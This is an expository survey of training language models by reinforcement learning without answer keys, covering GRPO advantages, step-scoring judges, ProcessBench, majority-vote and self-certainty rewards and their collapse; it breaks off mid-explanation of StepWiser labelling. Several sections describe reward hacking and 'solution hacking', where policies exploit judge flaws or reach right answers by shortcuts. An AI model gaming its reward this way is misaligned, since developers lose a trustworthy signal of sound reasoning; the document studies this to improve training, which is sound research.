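# Training language models to reason without answer keys, using generative judges that score each step

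## Rewarding reasoning with and without known answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train a language model to solve problems, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, a procedure scores them, and an update to the model's weights makes the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely. The model being trained is the *policy*, and each complete solution it writes is a *rollout*. In mathematics and programming, the score usually comes from checking the solution against a known correct answer or a set of existing tests.

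The alternative is to have a second language model judge the solution. The judge writes out a check of each step, and its judgment becomes the reward, so no answer key is needed. This could extend training to problems nobody has solved and to work that has no short answer. But it replaces an exact comparison with a judge that can make mistakes, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward whatever the judge accepts, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

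### How answer-checked training works

Training on known answers is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large, simple example in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model on reasoning problems without showing it any worked solutions. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box so that a simple rule could compare it with the correct one. For programming, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

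DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this training, both those that score whole solutions and those that score steps, because its researchers had seen policies exploit such models in large-scale runs. This is called *reward hacking*, where a policy raises its reward through flaws in how the reward is computed instead of by solving the task better. It is the main reason answer checking became the default.

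The algorithm that turns scores into updates is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of rollouts for the same problem and asks how each compares with the group. If the group's rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$, which earned reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

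Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage, which makes the tokens more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits the effect of any one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems at each training step.

If only A and D are correct among four rollouts, A to D, answer checking gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If a judge supplies the rewards instead and wrongly passes B, the mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to about 0.43.

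| Rollout | Actually right? | Answer-checked reward | Advantage | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | no | 0 | −1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | no | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.73 |
| D | yes | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |

One mistake moves B from −1 to +0.58, so training reinforces a wrong solution as strongly as the two right ones. The mistake also weakens the push toward A and D and strengthens the push away from C.

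The size of the whole update hardly registers the error. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the GRPO update on a problem equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-),$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction in weight space that makes the rewarded rollouts more likely, $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the unrewarded ones, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example $\sigma$ falls from 0.5 to 0.43. The update is nominally 13% weaker, while a third of what it steers toward is wrong. Someone watching only the rewards would see a group doing better than before.

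In the same formula, $\sigma$ is zero if all rollouts are right or all are wrong, and the policy learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick estimate from measured solve rates for 215,608 problems that this happens in 44% of groups of eight rollouts. Answer checking therefore needs problems whose answers a rule can compare, and a policy that already solves some of them some of the time. A judge that passed every rollout would also make $\sigma$ zero, which would waste compute but not corrupt the policy. A judge corrupts the policy when it tells solutions apart partly on the wrong grounds.

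### What a matching answer leaves out

Many tasks have no short answer to check. Research problems have no known answer yet, and a proof doesn't end in a number, which is why DeepSeekMath-V2, a later DeepSeek system, trains on judged proofs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) add in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that a single pass or fail at the end of a long solution gives very little information about which step was responsible for the result.

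The other limit is that bad reasoning can reach the right answer, even on problems that do have a key. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level mathematics check solutions from twelve open language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing at least one wrong step was 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for the harder MATH set, and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets at olympiad level. Answer checking would have given all of those solutions full reward. The models are now old, but the increase with difficulty matters because developers most want training to work on hard problems.

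In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in much stronger models. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut (numerical search, partial enumeration, a guessed formula, a recalled answer checked against one condition) instead of the derivation the problem is meant to test. They found it in 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. On the two harder levels, they audited 3,528 solutions from eleven models. The share of a model's credited answers that were shortcuts ranged from 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1, a deliberately weak comparison).

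Those rates come from a panel of language models, which Ren and colleagues checked against 300 solutions that subject experts had labelled without seeing the panel's verdicts. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. The team concludes that all its rates are lower bounds, which holds where shortcuts are common, as in the labelled set (35.2%). At the same error rates, though, false alarms would outnumber misses wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were shortcuts, so the lowest rates in the range may not be lower bounds.

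The audit's rates measure departures from the intended method, and logically unsound reasoning is only part of that. One of its examples asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. The audit counts this as a hack because it sidesteps the intended number theory, but it does prove the answer, since a number has only one prime factorization. Unsound reasoning is probably still a large part of what the rates measure, because guessed formulas and guessed answers dominated the flagged cases. When the team told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not derive the answer, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest wording. The share of answers both correct and properly derived fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%,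 so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts.

The primes example also shows a limit of step-by-step judging. Every step in it is true, so a judge that checks only whether each step is correct would pass it. Ren and colleagues make the same point about step-level error detection in general.

### Scoring the outcome and scoring the steps

An *outcome reward model* (ORM) gives one score to a whole solution, while a *process reward model* (PRM) scores the intermediate steps. Step scores are meant to improve credit assignment. If a ten-step solution fails at step seven, training can still reward the first six steps.

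GRPO calculates the advantage differently when each step has its own score. *DeepSeekMath* normalizes all the step scores in a group, then gives each token the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onward. A token in step three of a five-step solution therefore gets credit for steps three, four and five. A solution with many above-average steps accumulates more credit than one with few, so training can reward the policy for changing the number of steps it writes.

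Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad comparison of supervising final answers and supervising reasoning steps in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. The final answers were about equally accurate. With reward models choosing among sampled solutions, the error rate was 16.6% for models supervised on final answers and 14.8% for models trained to imitate human solutions. The reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, human raters found wrong steps in 12.4% of those from the best model trained only on final answers and 3.8% of those from the best method using step feedback.

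That gap looks like a strong case for step rewards, but the team's own results suggest another explanation. A model that first imitated human-written solutions and then trained on final answers had wrong steps in only 3.7% of its correct-answer solutions. Most of the improvement seems to come from having seen good human reasoning at the start, and step rewards added little on top. (The raters disagreed a lot, too: the 12.4% could be anything from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one objection or two counted as an error.)

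The next year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the case for process supervision at larger scale, using models that OpenAI fine-tuned from GPT-4. Choosing the best of many sampled solutions with a PRM solved 78.2% of a 500-problem MATH test set. On recent science and mathematics exams, this method reached 72.9%, against 63.8% with an ORM and 61.3% from taking the most common answer. But the team did not train a policy against the PRM. Picking from a fixed pool of solutions is an easier test than reinforcement learning, where training shifts the pool toward whatever scores well. Liu and colleagues found across the literature that step scores often work better for selecting solutions, while outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning, where PRMs can suffer severe reward hacking.

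### Judges that write and judges that only score

A *discriminative* PRM outputs a number or label for each step, with no explanation. Developers typically make one by replacing a language model's next-word prediction layer with a small layer that predicts a score. A generative PRM, or *step judge*, keeps the whole language model and generates its judgment as text, often after a *rationale* that works through the step.

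*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs. The discriminative model outputs a score for each step, such as 0.9. The direct generative model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is the score. The full step judge writes an analysis of the step, and can also write and run a short program to check it, before answering "Yes" or "No". In the paper's tests, the version that reasoned before answering clearly outperformed a direct generative model trained on the same labels.

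A judge that writes a rationale for each step is slower than a discriminative model, which scores a whole solution in one pass. The judge may produce far more text than the solution contains. However, a person can read why a step failed, and the judge can use more computation on a hard step or vote over several rationales. A written rationale still doesn't guarantee a correct judgment. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward from an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

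### Where step labels come from

Training a PRM requires labels for which steps are good, and people supplied the early ones. For PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid labellers rated about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Few teams can afford to collect labels this way for every new domain.

The common automatic substitute for human step labels is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step, then label the step with the share of completions that reach the known answer. Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask a strong language model whether the step is right. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that automatic methods that infer step labels from outcomes remove the human labeller but still depend on known answers or an outside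 verifier.

Labels estimated from completions also measure how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution drops a minus sign in step two. If the completing model corrects the error, or makes a second one that cancels it, many completions still reach the right answer and the wrong step gets a good label. On hard problems, a valid step can lead to no successful completions because the model cannot solve the rest. Zhao and colleagues met both problems when building their training data, including many wrong steps from which some completions succeeded. A PRM trained on such labels learns to predict success more than to check correctness. That may be suitable for guiding a search. If the aim is to stop rewarding unsound reasoning, however, it partly brings back the weakness of answer checking, because a wrong step still scores well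 if it often leads to the right answer.

### Three places where a known answer can enter

The term "reference-free" is ambiguous unless one specifies the stage, because a method can use a known answer or a whole reference solution when training the judge, prompting it, or rewarding the policy.

When the judge's training labels come from sampled completions, producing them requires the correct answer. Human labels aren't fully independent of the answer either. The PRM800K labellers saw the correct final answer for each problem, and the annotators in the 2022 comparison saw a full reference solution.

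A judge's prompt can include the known answer alongside the solution. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that, for questions with free-form answers, receives the expected answer and decides whether the response matches it. For tasks with no definite answer, such as creative writing, the same model receives only the question and the response.

When the answer is known, the policy's reward can be based only on whether its answer matches, as in RLVR, or the match can be one term added to the judge's score.

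A system can be reference-free at one stage and not at another. A PRM trained on PRM800K can score solutions to new problems without known answers in its prompt or in the reward, but the people who labeled its training data had the answers. ScalePRM, a more recent system, is meant to train the judge without known answers too. Answer keys can also influence a judge through its base model. Zhao and colleagues built their step judge on small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning ability came largely from answer-checked training. Nearly any strong judge today will depend indirectly on answer keys in this way, so comparisons between methods have to concern the stages that the experimenters control.

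### Measuring a judge before using it

The standard test of a step judge is ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues built from the expert annotations described above. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the judge must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. Only the first error counts, because later steps may follow logically from a wrong value, and people disagree about whether such steps are correct.

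The score is an F1: the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A judge that finds the first error in 80% of flawed solutions and clears 50% of correct ones gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.50}{0.80 + 0.50} \approx 0.615,$$

or 61.5. The ordinary average would be 65. The harmonic mean stays close to the weaker of the two numbers, so a judge that approves everything (0% and 100%) scores zero.

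In the original December 2024 tests, a 7-billion-parameter discriminative PRM trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, and one trained on labels from sampled completions averaged 31.5. QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model prompted only to check the solution, reached 71.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9. But the base model of the 56.5-point PRM scored only 19.9 when prompted to write critiques. The prompted models that did well were bigger or better at reasoning, so these results don't show that judges that write are better than judges that only score.

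A judge that is 80% accurate on correct solutions and 50% accurate on flawed ones gets the same F1 as a judge with those accuracies reversed, but the two do different harm in a GRPO group. The first passes more flawed solutions, as with rollout B above. The second rejects more correct ones, and if it had rejected D and passed only A, the rewards would have been 1, 0, 0, 0, and D, a correct solution, would have received an advantage of −0.58. F1 is also stricter than some uses require, since a judge that rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit, even though its *verdict*, the yes or no on the whole solution, was right.

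### Is checking easier than solving?

Training without answer keys relies on the assumption that a model can recognize a good solution more reliably than it can produce one. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats a solution as a path of deductions from the premises to the conclusion. Finding that path requires exploring many possible moves, while checking a proposed one only requires testing each link. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects this difference to the P versus NP question. Anyone with a checker can in principle solve a problem by proposing candidates and testing them all, so the extra difficulty of solving is the computation needed for that search. The argument assumes an exact checker, but a language model's judgment is approximate. Choosing solutions by that judgment raises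 their expected quality without guaranteeing that any of them is correct.

Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can find it can also check a proposed answer by comparison, but someone who can only check answers may need a long search to find it. When many answers are right, producing one can be easier than checking one. For example, drawing two networks that differ in structure is trivial, since they only need different numbers of links, but deciding whether two arbitrary large networks differ in structure or are the same network with the points relabelled is much harder. Proofs and long solutions have many acceptable forms, so they are not necessarily easier to check than to produce.

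The evidence on whether language models verify better than they generate is mixed. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-level checking on difficult open-ended mathematics, had three models judge the steps of their own solutions, and reports that the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows only that the models did better than a judge that calls every step correct, since such a judge would agree with the human annotators on exactly the correct steps, and its share of correct judgments would equal the share of correct steps. For factual recall, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds a robust gap between verification and generation only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. It also cites earlier work that found no gap on one question-answering set, and cases where models generate better than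 they verify.

ProcessBench's annotators only had to find the first wrong step, not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues report that the annotators still became hesitant and slow when they were unsure how to solve it, and the team eventually gave them reference solutions. Liu and colleagues see a similar dependence in language models, whose ability to judge is closely related to their ability to reason on their own. A judge may well be weakest on problems the policy cannot yet solve, where a reward without an answer key would be most useful.

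So the gap is an assumption to test for each judge, task and policy, and a benchmark score tests only part of it. ProcessBench measures judges on solutions that were not optimized to pass them. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps shifting toward whatever the judge accepts, so the judge's accuracy at the start of a run may not last until the end.

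## Majority votes and self-confidence as rewards, and why they collapse

The simplest way to train without an answer key also uses no judge. The reward is computed from the policy's own output, based on either how many of its rollouts reach the same answer or how confidently it writes them. Using either reward assumes that the answers a policy gives often or confidently tend to be right. This assumption often holds when training begins, but training can make it less accurate.

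### Rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, treats the most common final answer in a group of rollouts as if it were the known one. If $a_i$ is the final answer of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$, its reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among } a_1, \dots, a_G \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the most common answer is right, these are exactly the rewards that answer checking would give. Now suppose that 9 of 16 rollouts agree on a wrong answer and the other 7 are right. The mean reward is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50, which gives these advantages:

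| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from majority vote | Advantage from answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | +0.88 | −0.88 |
| Right | 7 | −1.13 | +1.13 |

Every advantage is the same size as under answer checking but has the opposite sign, so training pushes the policy the wrong way. The next time the policy samples this problem, the wrong answer will probably win by a larger margin. If all 16 rollouts come to agree, every advantage is zero, and the problem no longer provides any signal to correct the mistake.

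Majority voting does less damage when the wrong answers vary. If six of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer, three are right, and seven give various other wrong answers, the vote still correctly gives those seven no reward. The *reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that get the same reward as they would under answer checking. It is 7 out of 16 here and zero in the table above.

### Rewarding confidence

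Intuitor, another 2025 method, uses a reward called self-certainty, which needs no final answers to compare. For a solution $y$ to problem $x$, it is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy's prediction for the next token, $U$ is a distribution that makes every token in the vocabulary equally likely, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two are. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a 50–50 prediction scores 0, a 90–10 prediction scores 0.51 and a 99–1 prediction scores 1.61. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the likely token is the right one. (A judge's probability of answering "Yes", which RLME uses as a reward, is also a kind of confidence, but it concerns whether the solution is correct.)

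Other formulas for confidence have more obvious loopholes. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five rewards of this general kind, including majority voting, on a small Qwen model. Multiplying a solution's token probabilities favours short solutions, since each extra token lowers the product, and the policy's answers became too brief. Rewarding low average uncertainty per token favours predictable text, and the policy padded its solutions with repetition. Training degraded most slowly with self-certainty and majority voting.

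### How the collapse looks

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) tried majority voting and self-certainty as alternatives to its step judge. When the majority answer among 16 solutions was used as the label, accuracy at first stayed close to that of training with checked answers. It collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers, which earn the maximum reward. With self-certainty, the training reward rose steadily, but the share of test problems that the policy solved at least once in 16 attempts also collapsed after 150 steps, as the policy produced confident wrong answers.

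He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent this collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority votes as the reward, and early in the run it matched or beat answer-checked training on three competition benchmarks. Then the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the batch size for each update and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Performance eventually degraded under almost every setting. Combining the most stable settings postponed the collapse to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

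Taking more rollouts per problem made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with 8 or fewer lasted a full pass. More votes identify the policy's most likely answer more reliably, so training pushes the policy toward that answer more reliably, which drives the collapse.

The two teams got different results for self-certainty. In He and colleagues' runs, it was unusually stable but brought little improvement. The slower decline may come from their different policy and settings, and it gives little reason to prefer self-certainty as a reward.

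### Why agreement sharpens the policy

He and colleagues explain the first part of this pattern with a theorem about majority voting. Suppose the most common answer to a problem has probability $p$ under the current policy. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from that policy, and the policy that does this best gives the same answer probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}.$$

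Each complete update therefore multiplies the odds of the winning answer, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the probability of the wrong answer with 9 votes out of 16 rises from 56% to 78%, then 90%, then 96% in three complete updates. A real training step moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way.

The theorem assumes that the winning answer never changes and that each update makes at least some minimum progress. Under those conditions, the winning answer's probability approaches 1, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks by at least a fixed proportion with each update. In the limit, the policy drops every solution that reaches a different answer and keeps the rest in their original proportions, so it learns no new way to solve the problem. The paper calls this *sharpening*.

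To test the theorem, the team trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts each. The most common answer to each problem began with between 7% and 15% of the rollouts, well short of a majority. After 50 steps, those same answers each had more than 98%. Another test used a confidence reward and trained on 25 problems one at a time. Training changed whether the policy's most likely answer was right on only three of them. On the other 22, it strengthened the policy's existing preference.

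The proof covers only majority voting. He and colleagues sketch an extension to other rewards, but it doesn't cover self-certainty, because a more probable solution doesn't always have a higher self-certainty score. The derivation also measures drift from the current policy, which changes at every step, so nothing in it keeps the policy near its starting point. In principle, a penalty for drifting from the original model would stop the sharpening at some point. But at the strength the team tried, $\beta = 0.005$, the same formula would let the odds grow by a factor of $e^{200}$, and in practice the penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

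A bigger gap is that sharpening alone doesn't explain why accuracy falls. If the policy settled on the original majority answer to every problem, it would end up as accurate as a majority vote of the original model. That vote is usually more accurate than a single rollout, so accuracy should rise and level off. For accuracy to fall well below that level, the majority answer must switch from right to wrong on many problems, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The team observed stability when training on single problems, where no other problem could interfere.

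### Why many problems are worse than few

The number of training problems does make a large difference. He and colleagues trained on subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems, but with 512 or more the policy consistently hacked the reward. Training on 32 problems left the policy close to its starting point, while training on 512 moved it about twice as far. The team suggests that a small set makes the policy memorize a few isolated answers, while a large one changes its general behaviour. They also trained on only the 40 competition problems they wanted to solve. That run improved and stabilized, which suggests that majority voting is safer for adapting to a small set of problems than for general training.

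Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mechanism for the dependence on size. Some of a model's parameters affect mostly one problem, while others push the answers to all problems the same way, for example toward a particular number or a short answer. Ding's simplified model gives each problem two possible answers and writes the policy's preference on problem $i$ as

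$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem, $v$ is shared by all of them, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared influence. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, but $v$ collects signal from every problem.

Two processes then race each other. Each problem becomes more confident in its own majority answer, and any slight shared bias grows. The bias can grow only while problems are undecided, which in the model with three rollouts per problem means that the favoured answer has a probability below about 79%. If the problems become confident first, they keep their separate answers. If the bias wins, they all converge on one answer, the reward goes to its maximum and accuracy drops to chance. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one but not the growth of the bias, so there is a critical number of problems,

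$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\big[F^\star / F(a)\big]}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the bias that random sampling creates, $F(a)$ is the speed at which a problem with initial confidence $a$ sharpens, and $F^\star$ is that speed at the edge of the undecided range. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the critical number to about a quarter, and a less confident starting model collapses with fewer problems. In one set of simulations, the critical number was about 536 problems. Under identical settings, runs well below that number kept their initial accuracy, and runs well above it fell to chance.

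Ding also trained a small Transformer, not a language model, to decide which half of six digits has the larger sum. Removing the shared direction from the network prevented collapse in every run, and putting it back caused collapse again, which is good causal evidence for the mechanism in a small network. But predictions based on measurements of the untrained policy were right in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Nearly all the errors underestimated the risk, so a developer couldn't yet use the formula to choose a safe number of problems.

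A bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems stopped the network from giving the same answer to every problem. Accuracy still fell to chance, because the answers came to follow another shared pattern unrelated to the task.

### Changing how the vote is counted

In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) try to prevent a wrong majority answer from becoming the label. After the policy generates its normal rollouts, the method makes a temporary copy of it and applies one training step that lowers the probability of the tokens the copy was most confident about. The copy then generates a second group of rollouts. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its shares in the two groups, which favors answers that are common in both.

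In the example above, 9 of the 16 normal rollouts give the wrong answer and 7 give the right one. If the disrupted copy gives the wrong answer 4 times and the right one 6 times, the harmonic means are 0.35 for the wrong answer and 0.40 for the right one, so the right answer wins. Rollouts with the winning answer get a reward of 1, and those with the original majority answer still get 0.5. The method depends on right answers being more robust to the disruption than popular wrong ones.

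Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. These are their average accuracies on eight benchmarks, in percent:

| Policy | Before training | Majority vote | Dual Consensus | Answer-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

For the Llama model, the repair recovers nearly all of the benefit of answer checking, whereas majority voting had achieved almost nothing. For the largest Qwen model, it adds only 0.7 points to majority voting and remains 2.6 points below answer checking. The runs lasted two passes through the data, and He and colleagues' best-tuned majority-vote run collapsed only after about four. The scores therefore show a better label early in training, but they don't establish whether the method prevents collapse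 or postpones it.

### Why some models gain from weak rewards

The Llama model gained half a point from majority voting, while the Qwen models gained more than five points. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of difference across mathematics, science and graph puzzles in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Salman Rahman is also the first author of *ScalePRM*.) They weakened the usual training by using very few examples, wrong answer keys, or no answer key.

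With eight correctly labelled mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off at step 302. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B levelled off at step 170 with a gain of 32.1 points, and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct at step 55 with a gain of 10.8. Rahman and colleagues conclude that a long climb in the training reward goes with learning that transfers, while a fast one suggests memorization. The relation is loose, since the Qwen model with the shorter climb gained slightly more. The comparison between model families is also confounded by training stage. Only the Llama model had been instruction-tuned, so part of Qwen's gain may come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

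The team corrupted the answer keys by replacing correct answers with the wrong answer the model gave most often. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama got worse on those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen on graph puzzles. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same however many labels were wrong, so it learned the false answers about as easily as the true ones.

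Removing the answer key was more damaging. Majority voting helped only the mathematics-specialized Qwen model, on mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. A model can tolerate 70% wrong labels but not a majority vote, probably because the wrong labels were fixed before training, while the errors in a vote change with the policy and become more consistent as the policy sharpens.

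The team then looked for a property that would predict which models learn. Variety among the rollouts did not, since Llama's solutions to mathematics problems were more varied than Qwen's. What they call *reasoning faithfulness* was a better predictor. A language model labels each rollout aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, depending on whether the written reasoning sufficiently supports the final answer and doesn't contradict it. The score is the share of rollouts with a given label, usually the share of correct answers labelled aligned. It doesn't show whether the model actually used the written reasoning to reach its answer.

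On mathematics, Llama had a much lower aligned share than Qwen, so many of its correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them. On science, the shares were high for every model, and the variety of aligned solutions was the useful measure. A language-model judge assigned the labels, and the team checked it against people only on a small scale, so the labels have some of the same weaknesses as the judges described in later sections.

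If unsupported reasoning is the problem, teaching better reasoning beforehand should help. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B-Base on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full reasoning traces or only the final written solutions. They did this both with and without first training the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. After fine-tuning on the traces, the model gained substantially from eight examples and from majority voting, and its aligned share rose. Fine-tuning on only the solutions did not produce these improvements, even after the extra mathematical text. Combining the text and the traces gave the best results in all three weak settings, including 70% wrong labels. The off-the-shelf Instruct version stayed flat or got worse in all three.

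This shows that preparation can rescue a model that fails under weak rewards. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, since the traces also taught the model other things, such as writing much longer solutions. The preparation also relied on answer keys before reinforcement learning began, because the team kept only traces with correct final answers.

How long a model can train on majority-vote rewards before collapsing may indicate how well prepared it is for answer-checked training. He and colleagues recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1% for seven models, and the models that lasted longer also gained more from answer-checked training. The test used less than a fifth of the tokens of full training runs. As defined, it requires known answers, because reward accuracy is measured against answer-checked rewards, although He and colleagues describe it as needing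 none.

### What this means for gains on Qwen models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reported that random or deliberately incorrect rewards could improve some models, sometimes as much as correct rewards, but that the effect often did not carry over to other model families. A later study by He and colleagues found something similar with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong and trained it with those majority answers as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, yet accuracy on two competition benchmarks had improved. They attribute such early gains to the model becoming more decisive on other problems, where its preferred answer happens to be right. Earlier work they cite points to the model learning the correct output format.

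So a higher score on a Qwen model is weak evidence that a reward recognizes correct reasoning. Training with random rewards tests whether the updates alone would have raised the score. *ScalePRM* includes such a run, and its accuracy stayed flat. This doesn't rule out sharpening, because a random reward doesn't favour common answers and a judge might. A judge that mostly approves what the policy already tends to write would beat random rewards in the same way majority voting does. A stricter test would compare the judge with a majority-vote run stopped at its best point, before it collapses, preferably on a second model family as well.

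## Step judges that still learn from known answers

Unlike a majority vote, a judge that checks the reasoning can give a reward that doesn't simply follow the policy's existing preferences. But developers must first teach the judge to recognize bad steps, which is easiest with an answer key. The four main systems below keep known answers out of the judge's prompt but use them to train the judge, reward the policy, or both.

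### How StepWiser divides and labels a solution

*STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues at Meta, 2025) first changes how a solution is divided into steps. Developers often cut a solution at every blank line, which can separate "for the second term, we have" from the equation that follows, and neither piece makes much sense alone. The team instead taught the policy to mark its own *chunks*, each with a single purpose such as setting up an equation or finishing a calculation. To do this, they sampled solutions from the policy, kept only those with correct answers, had a larger model divide them according to written rules, and fine-tuned the policy on the result.

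The 7-billion-parameter policy then wrote 6.8 steps per solution instead of 9.9, with no change in its accuracy on MATH-500. A smaller judge trained on chunks scored 36.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.0 for one trained on pieces cut at blank lines. *Smarter Not Harder* similarly scores whole thoughts when rewarding a policy, because rewards for every small step can be too dense.

To label the chunks, Xiong and colleagues used 40,000 problems that the policy solved in some of 16 attempts but not all. From the end of each chunk, the policy completed the solution 16 more times. The estimated value of chunk $i$ is the share of completions that reach the known answer:

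$$\hat{Q}_i = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_{i,j},$$

where $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if completion $j$ is right and 0 otherwise. The team compared three ways to turn these values into labels:

- The absolute rule labels a chunk good if $\hat{Q}_i > 0$, so a single successful completion is enough.
- The ratio rule labels it good if $\hat{Q}_i / \hat{Q}_{i-1} > \gamma$, with $\gamma = 0.7$ for the larger model.
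- The effective-reward rule labels it good if $\hat{Q}_i + \alpha(\hat{B}_i - \hat{B}_{i-1}) > 0$. Here $\hat{B} = 1-(1-\hat{Q})^4$ is the chance that at least one of four completions succeeds, and $\alpha$ is 0.8 for the larger model.

Suppose 60% of completions succeed before a chunk and only 10% after it. Something in the chunk has probably gone wrong, but the absolute rule still labels it good. The ratio is 0.17, well below 0.7, and the effective reward is $0.10 + 0.8(0.34 - 0.97) = -0.40$, so both relative rules label it bad. They can disagree about smaller drops:

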